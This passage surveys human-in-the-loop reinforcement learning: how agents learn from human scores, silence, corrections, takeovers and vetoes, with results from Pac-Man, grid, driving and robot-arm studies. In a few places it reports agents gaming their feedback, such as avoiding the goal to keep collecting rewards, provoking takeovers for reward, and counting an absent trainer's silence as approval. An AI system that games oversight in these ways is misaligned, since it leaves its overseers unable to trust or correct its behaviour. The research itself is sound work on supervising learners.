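In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) found that people trained agents better than a program did. They asked 26 volunteers to label the moves in recorded Pac-Man games, and gave the labels to learning agents that assumed the labels were 70% accurate. On two boards, these agents averaged 462 and 413 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 and 372 for agents with a simulated trainer and 426 and 354 for agents with no trainer. The simulated trainer labelled any departure from one way of winning as wrong, whereas the volunteers accepted any sensible move. The recordings also paused after each move, so the volunteers didn't have to react quickly.

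Cederborg and colleagues point out that the assumption of independent mistakes is weak because a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. Five "wrong" labels may be one misunderstanding repeated five times, but at C = 0.8 the formula gives near certainty that the action is wrong.

### What a trainer's silence can mean

The volunteers gave no label for 30 percent of the moves. Advise discards such moves, as TAMER does, but a missing label can be informative. For example, a dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and never scolds can show disapproval by withholding a treat.

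Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model of these habits. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊, and after one that seems wrong, with probability μ₋. The chances of silence are then

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

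If a trainer usually praises and seldom punishes, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14 percent of right actions and 86 percent of wrong ones. If the agent initially gave an action a 50 percent chance of being right, silence lowers that estimate to 14 percent. With the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, for a trainer who usually punishes and seldom praises, silence raises it to 86 percent. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information, and the labels count exactly as they do in Advise with C = 1 − ε.

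Loftin and colleagues turned the model into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which must be given the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. It starts with a guess at the policy the trainer wants and estimates from the record how often this trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

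In user studies, people trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats that came from 12 points around the edge of the screen. Of 227 training sessions with volunteers, 125 had mostly praise, 93 had both praise and punishment, six had mostly punishment and three had little of either. Some of the volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers, where training by reward alone is common. Among paid online workers, 446 of 519 sessions had plenty of both praise and punishment, so one group's training habits are a poor guide to another's.

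The first study compared SABL with two algorithms that average the scores as numbers, one of which ignored silence while the other counted it as 0. The dog learned a fully correct policy in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, and in 17 and 19 percent with the others. SABL used equal values of μ₊ and μ₋ here, so it learned nothing from silence, and its lead came from treating the labels as evidence. The second study tested the value of silence, and I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 percent of sessions against 23 percent for SABL. Loftin and colleagues think SABL did worse than before because more of the second group had experience with dogs and punished less, which left it with fewer labels. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat came from, which made the task easier.

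Making a wrong assumption about a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. In simulations on a larger grid, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the policy of a trainer who mostly praised, while SABL needed 153 when it ignored silence. When SABL assumed that the same trainer mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated silence as approval when the trainer meant it as criticism.

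Cederborg and colleagues also tried treating silence as approval. Their agents did better this way, even with labels from people who had been told that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. The researchers are cautious about this result because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so an agent that assumed approval of every recorded move also did better than one that assumed disapproval.

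An agent that treats silence as approval will also do so when the trainer has stopped watching. Under the settings above for a trainer who mostly punishes, an agent that takes the same action twice while the trainer is out of the room becomes 97 percent sure that the action is right. TAMER would learn nothing from those two steps, which makes it slower but safer.

A trainer's habits can also change during a session. One participant in the rat study praised every correct response at first, then only some of them as the dog improved, so silence meant "wrong" early on but very little later. Neither SABL nor I-SABL can represent this change.

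### The same step after good and bad behaviour

This participant's feedback depended on how well the dog had been doing. TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state stays the same throughout, however well the learner is doing. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

In one experiment, online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow goal as fast as possible without walking through green cells. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at 0. Each participant was told that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and saw examples of all three.

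The dog was in fact following a script and ignored the scores. Each participant watched three runs. In the first two, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, another saw a middling dog that avoided them by a needlessly long route, and another saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the middling route. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the scores for the first step of that run, which was the same step for everyone:

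| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved worse before and to punish it otherwise. The group that had watched bad behaviour differed significantly from both other groups. Those two groups, at −18.3 and −10.8, did not differ significantly from each other, and the gap may be due to chance. Individual scores varied widely in all three groups.

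Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less praise as an agent improves. Tiredness could explain that, but not why one group praised a step that the others punished. If people's feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour as well as on its action, there is no single score H(s, a) for TAMER to learn.

### The advantage as a model of the trainer

The advantage, Q minus V, changes in a similar way. Take three agents on the lava grid that differ only in what they do in b1. A bad agent always goes right, a middling one always goes left and then round through a2, and a good one goes up. Going left has the same Q for all three, 0.531, but a different advantage:

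| Usual move in b1 | V(b1) | Advantage of going left | Mean score in the dog experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the lava | −200 | +200.5 | +9.8 |
| Left, the long way round | 0.531 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Up, the shortest safe route | 0.656 | −0.125 | −10.8 |

People's scores have the same sign as the advantage for the bad agent and the good one, but not for the middling agent, where the advantage of doing the usual thing is 0 and people gave a clearly negative score. Those participants knew that a shorter safe route existed and had just seen the dog ignore two runs of feedback, so they may have been judging it by what it should have done. The experiment shows that the dog's record affects people's scores, but not that the scores equal the advantage, even on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 extension of COACH, nevertheless takes that equality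 as its starting point.

The advantage also accounts for the way praise tapers off, as MacGlashan and colleagues show. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

As the agent starts to choose one action nearly every time, V(s) approaches that action's Q, so the action's advantage approaches 0. Once the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and the trainer needs to respond only to mistakes. This removes the incentive to walk in circles. For an agent that already walks to the goal, each step forward from c2 earns 0, and the step back from d2 earns about −0.17.

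### COACH

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the trainer in the place of the critic in an actor-critic method. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and f for the trainer's score, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Moving θ along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. A positive score moves θ in that direction, a negative score moves it in the opposite direction, and silence counts as 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent taking likely actions more often and so collecting more scores for them.

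For a robot that acts many times a second, the algorithm has to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and it should let one score affect several actions. COACH does both with a fixed delay of d steps and an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the state and action of d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the record fades. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, on a test robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Ordinary scores of +1 and −1 used λ = 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in just under half a second. A score of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve. A trainer could use this score to reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour, including any mistakes in it.

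The "convergent" in the name refers to a proof that the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The proof requires the trainer's average score for each action to equal Q under the agent's current policy, apart from an amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets this condition because it subtracts V(s) from every action's Q. A trainer who is too harsh by the same amount whatever the agent does also meets it, and random errors average out. A trainer who is consistently lenient with one action breaks the condition. The trainer would also have to know the agent's policy exactly, but in practice people can only estimate it by watching.

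Convergence also does not keep the agent safe during training. In their grid tests, MacGlashan and colleagues used a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A new agent with such a policy could enter the lava before the trainer had given any scores.

### Training a robot with COACH and TAMER

One of the researchers used a game controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The researcher taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, first with COACH and then with TAMER for comparison. With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes.

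With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts. When it was taught to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, it learned how to behave near the cylinder but forgot some of what it had learned about the ball, and drifted off course. For the other behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence with a +4. This failed because TAMER has no way to credit such a long sequence.

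MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER uses small scores. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it drove forward.

For example, suppose the predicted score is 6 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. If the trainer gives a reward of +1 for staying still, that is less than the predicted 6, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction drops to 3.5, and driving forward now has the higher predicted score. A trainer who tapers off praise for a safe habit could therefore undo it without noticing. In COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

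The trainer in this test knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that suits it, such as larger rewards for larger improvements. The results show what a skilled trainer can do with the algorithm, but not how well it would work for someone who had never heard of it.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

Since nobody can be sure which kind of feedback a trainer will give, researchers have tested how algorithms perform with feedback they weren't designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. Under reward feedback, the trainer reports only the immediate reward of each step. Under policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 if it doesn't. Under advantage feedback, the trainer gives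 the action's advantage.

They found that the original COACH can go wrong under the first two because it ignores the discount factor. Suppose moving left earns 4 and then 10, and moving right earns 10 and then nothing. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and prefers left. Their variant, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies each score by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the run began. It also clears the trace at the start of each run and doesn't let it fade during the run.

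Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. For advantage feedback, the key step is showing that the advantages of later actions average 0 under the agent's own policy. They add noise to the credit for an earlier action but don't bias it, so on average only that action's own advantage remains.

They then ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a grid of ten cells by ten, with a program giving the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues had made a similar comparison with the original COACH in 2017, on a grid where a row of forbidden cells lay between the start and the goal:

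| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 2017 | Learned well | Failed | Mostly poor, and 14% of runs never did well |
| Q-learning, 2021 | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |
| TAMER, 2017 | Could fail to learn | Learned well | Poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved |
| TAMER, 2021 | Poor | Learned well | Had difficulty |
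| COACH, 2017 | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one | Learned well | Best of the three |
| E-COACH, 2021 | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |

TAMER does badly under reward feedback because it looks only one step ahead. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that human trainers don't usually give this kind of feedback, so the other two columns matter more in practice.

The two studies differ on whether Q-learning works with policy feedback. Shah and colleagues argue it should, because matching the trainer's policy at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and any other action loses a term. That sum never ends, but in the 2017 test the scores stopped when the agent reached the goal. The agent got +1 for each correct step and +5 when it got there, with γ at 0.99, and it learned to avoid finishing.

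The proof that E-COACH converges under policy feedback uses the same infinite sum. On a task that ends at the goal, an agent trained with E-COACH would therefore have the same incentive to stay near the goal without reaching it, even if the trainer labelled every step correctly.

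## Corrections and takeovers

A score carries less information than a correction, no matter how an algorithm interprets it. This is especially true when the action is a continuous value, such as a speed or steering angle. A score of −1 for driving at 0.4 metres per second doesn't show whether 0.3 or 0.5 would have been better, and the agent may need many more scores to find out.

But a trainer who notices a mistake may not correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver was right to step in, but the car should learn to avoid such situations, not to brake at the last moment. For some tasks, nobody can supply the right action. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) mentions a simulated walking robot that moves by setting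 the exact torque at each joint. People can judge how well it walks, but they can't operate it.

### "More" or "less"

A trainer who can't name the right speed may still know that the robot should slow down. *CueLearner* used directional corrections like this, and an older algorithm, corrective-advice COACH, relies on them entirely. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) credits it to Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar (2015). The name stands for "Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans", and the algorithm shares only its acronym with the COACH that puts the trainer in the place of the critic.

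For each dimension of the action, the trainer signals h = +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or 0 for no advice. The designer chooses a step size e in advance, and the correction is h · e. If a robot approaches someone at 0.4 metres per second, e is 0.2 and the trainer signals "less", the correction is −0.2. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a version for neural networks, in which the program stores the robot's state with the label 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and trains the network to output that speed.

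The original version also takes account of earlier advice. As *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it, the program keeps a prediction H(s) of the trainer's advice in each state and updates it after every signal:

H(s) ← H(s) + β[h − H(s)]

The size of H(s) then scales the correction. If the trainer has mostly signalled "less" in this state, H(s) might be −0.5. With β = 0.3, the new signal moves it to −0.65, and the speed changes by 0.65 × (−0.2) = −0.13, to 0.27. If the earlier advice was mixed and H(s) was 0.2, the same signal moves it to −0.16, and the speed drops only to about 0.37. The smaller change makes sense if mixed advice means the speed is nearly right, but less so if the trainer is confused, because the agent then reacts weakly to a correction that may be urgent.

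*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises this family of algorithms for assuming that the shifted action is the best one. If a trainer wants 0.1 metres per second and signals "less" at 0.4, the algorithm may produce a label of 0.2, and the network will train on it as if it were correct. The paper's method treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions and combines the sets. For example, "less" at 0.4 rules out speeds of 0.4 and above, and a later "more" at 0.05 rules out speeds of 0.05 and below. The speeds in between stay acceptable until another correction narrows the range.

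With all these methods, the trainer responds only after the robot has driven at 0.4 metres per second. To change the robot's behaviour as it happens, the trainer has to take the controls.

### Copying the trainer

During a takeover, the program can record the state, the action the agent proposed, the action the trainer took instead, and the moment the trainer stepped in. The main algorithms differ in which of these they learn from.

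*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses only the trainer's actions. The method grew out of behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to copy recordings of a person doing the task. A cloned policy may make a small error, reach a state that is missing from the recordings, and then make a larger error. DAgger, an earlier algorithm, fills this gap by having the trainer give the right action in states that the agent itself has reached. However, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the person or the agent is in control. A person driving a car this way has control only some of the time, so the car seems to respond with a lag, and people tend to overcorrect.

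HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated") lets the trainer decide when to take over. The agent drives the car until the trainer sees it getting into danger, and the trainer then has full control until the car is safe again. The program records only what the trainer does during these recoveries, adds it to the earlier recordings, and trains the policy to copy all the recorded actions.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each policy began with 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. They also trained and tested policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the first 5,000 samples of test driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and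 left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to prove much.

Takeovers also helped identify where the finished policy was likely to be dangerous. Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the policy's several networks disagreed each time the trainer took over, then averaged the later readings to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started in states above it.

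HG-DAgger relies on the trainer for safety during training, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

### Learning from the moment of a takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses the trainer's decision to step in as the reward signal. The action just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other action gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total reward. The trainer's own actions go into the data, but the agent gets no extra reward for copying them.

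On the slippery floor at c2, above the lava, the environment's reward favoured the short route, while the trainer preferred the detour. If the trainer takes over every time the agent steps from b2 to c2, that step gets a reward of −1. The agent learns to go round through row 3, even if the trainer steers clumsily after each takeover. But the agent gets no extra reward for reaching the goal at e1. If it bumps into the wall at a1 for ever, it gets 0 on every step, the highest reward available. The trainer therefore has to take over when the agent wastes time as well as when it is in danger.

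Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in simulation with programs as trainers. Such a program usually took over if a separate value function rated its own action clearly above the agent's. Its judgement could therefore be much better than its control of the robot. They also tried takeovers at random moments. Scores are percentages of a reference expert's score:

| Task | Trainer's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
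|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |

RLIF performed far better than the weak trainers, while HG-DAgger stayed much closer to their level. The results with random takeovers show how much RLIF's advantage depended on timing. In further tests, RLIF did worse as the value function used to decide when to take over became less accurate.

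The theory in the same paper explains the pattern. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_act the value of the policy the trainer follows when in control, and V_judge the value of the policy the trainer uses as a standard for judging the agent. Luo and colleagues prove these limits on how far each method can fall short of V*:

RLIF: min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: V* − V_act + δε / (1 − γ)

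Here δ is how much worse the agent's action must be than the trainer's before the trainer steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the trainer's choices. For RLIF, the first term depends on the trainer's judgement or the trainer's control, whichever is better, while for DAgger it depends only on the trainer's control.

A person then used RLIF to train a real robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, the arm succeeded every time. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95 percent of the time after seven rounds of training.

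### Keeping the task's reward

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that adds a reward for completing the task. Before training the robot, the researchers teach a classifier to recognise success from camera images. During training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements.

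The program keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other holds data collected during training. The trainer's actions during a takeover go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each update draws half its examples from each store. The agent therefore learns from the trainer's actions more often than it would if it sampled all the data equally, though their estimated value still depends on whether they lead to reward.

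The researchers trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard and fitting a timing belt. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. The robots succeeded in every test, usually 100 trials per task, while robots trained by imitation succeeded in an average of 49.7 percent. For most tasks, the imitation robots used HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help. Takeovers were impractical on two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so for these the imitation robots copied 50 or 200 demonstrations.

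In another test, the robot received 200 demonstrations instead of takeovers. Its success rate fell to 48 percent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100 percent on the flipping task. Takeovers seem to matter most when the robot must keep adjusting its movements to what it sees.

Luo and colleagues advise trainers to make short, specific corrections and warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. Such takeovers lead the agent to overestimate the value of the robot's poor moves, because in the data those moves are followed by a reward that the trainer earned.

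When the robot trained on tasks involving contact, a separate controller added to the trainer's protection by limiting how hard the arm could push, which made it safer for the robot to try random actions. The motherboard used for several tasks still worked after training.

### Which agents can surpass the trainer

| Method | What the agent learns from | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The trainer's actions | How well the trainer performs the task |
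| RLIF | The timing of takeovers | How well the trainer judges the agent |
| HIL-SERL | The task's reward | How well the reward describes the task |

An agent that only imitates its trainer cannot tell a good recovery from a hesitant one. It may be steadier than the trainer, but its objective does not favour better ways of doing the task.

HIL-SERL can improve on the trainer because discounting favours speed. The agent tries variations on what the trainer did and keeps the ones that finish sooner. On average, the imitating robots finished in 9.6 seconds and the HIL-SERL robots in 5.4 seconds. If a robot acts ten times a second, γ is 0.99, and the reward for success is 1, the discounted reward at the start is about 0.38 for the slower time and 0.58 for the faster one.

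The same freedom lets the agent discard the trainer's caution. At c2, a HIL-SERL agent would store the trainer's detours but still return to the short route if that earned more reward. An RLIF agent would keep to the detour, because its only reward comes from the trainer's decisions. Surpassing the trainer therefore helps if the trainer was slow or clumsy, but is risky if the trainer was careful about something the reward does not cover.

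### Proxy values

Proxy value propagation (PVP) uses both the action the trainer took and the one the trainer overrode. When the trainer takes over in state s, the program trains the agent's value estimates to satisfy

Q(s, trainer's action) = +1

Q(s, agent's proposed action) = −1

These are proxy values, because they stand for the trainer's approval and do not predict any reward. The program then spreads them to other states with the usual Q-learning rule, leaving out the reward:

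Q(s, a) → γ max Q(s′, a′)

With γ = 0.9, the value of an action that leads to the takeover state moves towards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of the action before that moves towards 0.81, so the agent learns to head for states where the trainer has shown it what to do. RLIF would have given the action just before the takeover a reward of −1.

Peng and colleagues first considered a simpler design that gave the agent a reward of +1 for the trainer's actions. The agent could not receive a −1 for its own proposal, because the proposal was never carried out and its resulting state was unknown. In a preliminary test, the agent learned nothing useful because it could collect the most reward by behaving badly and making the trainer take over.

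They tested PVP in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, and let people take over with a keyboard. The table compares it with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used a programmed reward, and with two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and IWR:

| Method | Steps in training | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,760 | 82% |
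| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 47% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |

PVP needed much less human driving than the imitation methods and produced a far better driver, though not as good as the person, who succeeded 97 percent of the time. PVP did not have the fewest crashes, perhaps because the agent was in control more of the time. It had 1.9 crashes per thousand steps, compared with 2.8 for SAC and 1.3 for a person driving alone. PVP had 77 crashes in total and SAC had 2,760, mainly because PVP finished in far fewer steps. In a similar test with a gamepad, training took about an hour.

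PVP also removes the random actions that agents normally use to explore. Participants found a jittery agent exhausting to supervise and had trouble reacting when it suddenly swerved. In another driving simulator, CARLA, the standard version succeeded in 73 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for a version with random actions.

Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how much undesired behaviour can occur while someone supervises. The expected number of undesired actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

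(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the probability that the agent does something undesired on a given step and the trainer fails to intervene, ε is the probability that the trainer's own action is undesired, and ψ is the share of steps under the trainer's control. With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.74. If the trainer never made a driving error, the limit would fall to 1, all of it from missed mistakes. The formula counts every undesired action equally, so a scrape and a fatal collision each add 1.

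PVP assumes that the trainer pays attention throughout and always demonstrates good behaviour. It treats every step without a takeover as acceptable, so when the trainer is inattentive, it counts whatever the agent does as approved. Some methods for interpreting scores treat a trainer's silence as approval in the same way.

### From the simulator to the pavement

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. They added an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the trainer's actions. Neither robot had earlier training or a programmed reward. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of human supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

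The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images, with people sometimes walking into its path. The researchers compared it with a robot that had copied about 2,000 steps of human driving, and ran 20 trials of each test:

| Corridor test | Imitation only | Adapted PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a moving person | 45% | 90% |
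| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, both robots learned to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated during training. The imitating robot failed on all of those turns.

These results are striking for seven minutes of human time, but not yet good enough for a robot that works near people without a supervisor. The delivery robot collided with something or got stuck in two of the 20 trials with a moving person.

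### When the trainer fumbles

HG-DAgger and PVP both assume that the trainer's actions during a takeover are good. This is reasonable when the trainer holds a steering wheel, but less so when the trainer controls a whole humanoid body. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, used a humanoid with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset must first match the robot's pose, and the robot then copies the operator's movements. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back, and a robot trained to imitate them learns to do the same.

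ROVE therefore divides each recording into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage in which the task moves forward again. It gives every step a penalty of 1 and the end of the adaptation stage a penalty of 500, the same as for failing the task. States before that point have values below −500, while the value of a later state is reduced only by the number of steps left. The value estimates are therefore low for both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling, and higher for the recovery.

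The method also estimates values optimistically. Suppose half the recordings from a certain state finish in 100 more steps and the other half in 300. The average value is −200. ROVE weights outcomes better than its estimate by 0.7 and worse ones by 0.3, which raises the estimate to −160. This is closer to what a good operator achieved, so a mediocre action looks worse by comparison. The program then labels the 30 percent of actions with the highest advantage as good and the rest as bad. The robot's policy, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements, trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot works alone, the program steers it towards the kind of action labelled good.

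Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread into a toaster. Each round added 69 to 104 episodes. The operator was in control for about a quarter of the time on the whiteboard task and 5 percent on the toaster task. HG-DAgger, using the same kind of recordings, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

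The researchers also moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, which left the fumbling in the part marked as recovery. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent. That fits their explanation, but each test had only 20 trials, so the drop was from 13 successes to 10.

*OHP-RL* makes a weaker assumption about takeovers, that the trainer's action was better than the one it replaced but not necessarily the best. The agent learns from the task's reward, as in HIL-SERL, and an extra term pulls its policy towards the trainer's action and away from the rejected one. A learned "gate" sets the strength of the pull in each state. In states where the trainer took over, the gate aims for

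σ(Q(s, trainer's action) − Q(s, agent's current action))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the trainer's action is worth 0.5 more than the agent's, the gate's target is 0.62. If the agent has since found an action worth 0.5 more than the trainer's, the target falls to 0.38, so the trainer's influence weakens but doesn't disappear. In states where the trainer never stepped in, training pushes the gate towards 0.

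One task was to press a bell from above. The robot received a reward for any successful press, and without the extra term it tended to make risky sideways movements close to the bell. With the extra term, it learned the approach the trainer had been enforcing. The gate was strongest near the bell, where a sideways approach was most dangerous.

The other two tasks were pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. These are the success rates without human help, including a modified PVP and SiLRI, which trains an extra policy to imitate the takeovers:

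| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Modified PVP | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test in its own paper but had a success rate of only 16 percent with the sandbag. The tasks and training conditions differed, and the researchers who ran each comparison had designed the winning method, so the rankings are less certain than they appear from the individual percentages. HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL are still commonly used for comparison, for instance in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses five robot tasks to test another way of learning from takeovers.

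In a final experiment, the trainer used takeovers only to move the robot away from danger, instead of guiding it back towards its task. SiLRI's success rate with the sandbag fell from 66 to 30 percent, because it was imitating the trainer's retreats. OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52 percent. A trainer who steps in purely for safety will often act this way, so even an algorithm that allows for imperfect takeovers learns the task less well from them.

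## Vetoing dangerous actions

By the time a trainer takes control, the agent has usually already started to go wrong. A veto blocks an action before the agent takes it, so it can in principle prevent even a single catastrophic action. It also requires less of the trainer, who has to recognise a dangerous proposal but doesn't have to perform the task.

### A program between the agent and its environment

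TAMER, COACH and most of the other methods described so far are part of the agent and determine how it turns feedback into policy changes, so they don't work for agents that learn differently. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to supervise any learning agent without knowing how it works.

One approach puts a program between the agent and the environment. The agent sends its actions to the program and receives states and rewards from it, and the trainer acts only through the program. The trainer can change the rewards to give live scores or apply potential-based shaping. The trainer can also change the states, for example to hide confusing details or to connect the agent to a simulator until the trainer considers it ready for the real environment. Changing the actions lets the trainer veto dangerous ones before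 they reach the environment.

Researchers can replace the agent and keep the program. The drawback is that the agent can't ask the trainer useful questions, and the trainer can't fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

Abel and colleagues illustrate a veto on a small grid where, again, entering the lava costs 200 and reaching the goal earns 1. Suppose the agent in b1 proposes to go right, into the lava at c1:

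1. The program shows the proposal to the trainer, who objects.
2. The program sends nothing to the environment, so the agent stays in b1.
3. The agent receives the state b1 again, with a reward of −200.
4. The agent lowers its estimate for "right", exactly as it would after a real fall.
5. The program stores the pair "b1, right" and blocks it automatically from then on.

After a veto, the agent is unharmed and the run continues. The agent can enter the lava only from b1, c2 and d1, so the trainer can leave after three vetoes but must stay until the agent proposes the third dangerous action, which may take a long time. The agent gets no signal that a person stepped in, only a large penalty and the same state as before.

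When a human vetoes an action, the system can simply send no action in a grid world, where nothing changes until the agent's next move. A moving car keeps going without a new command, which is a reason to send a safe action instead, as Saunders and colleagues do.

Abel and colleagues tested vetoes on two simple tasks, using a program in place of the human. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which they made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. One agent received a large penalty whenever it broke the limit, while the program blocked the other from breaking it. After 400,000 actions the two performed about equally well, but over the whole period the unblocked agent's total reward was about five times worse. The blocks did not seem to disrupt learning, even though they sometimes left an action with no effect.

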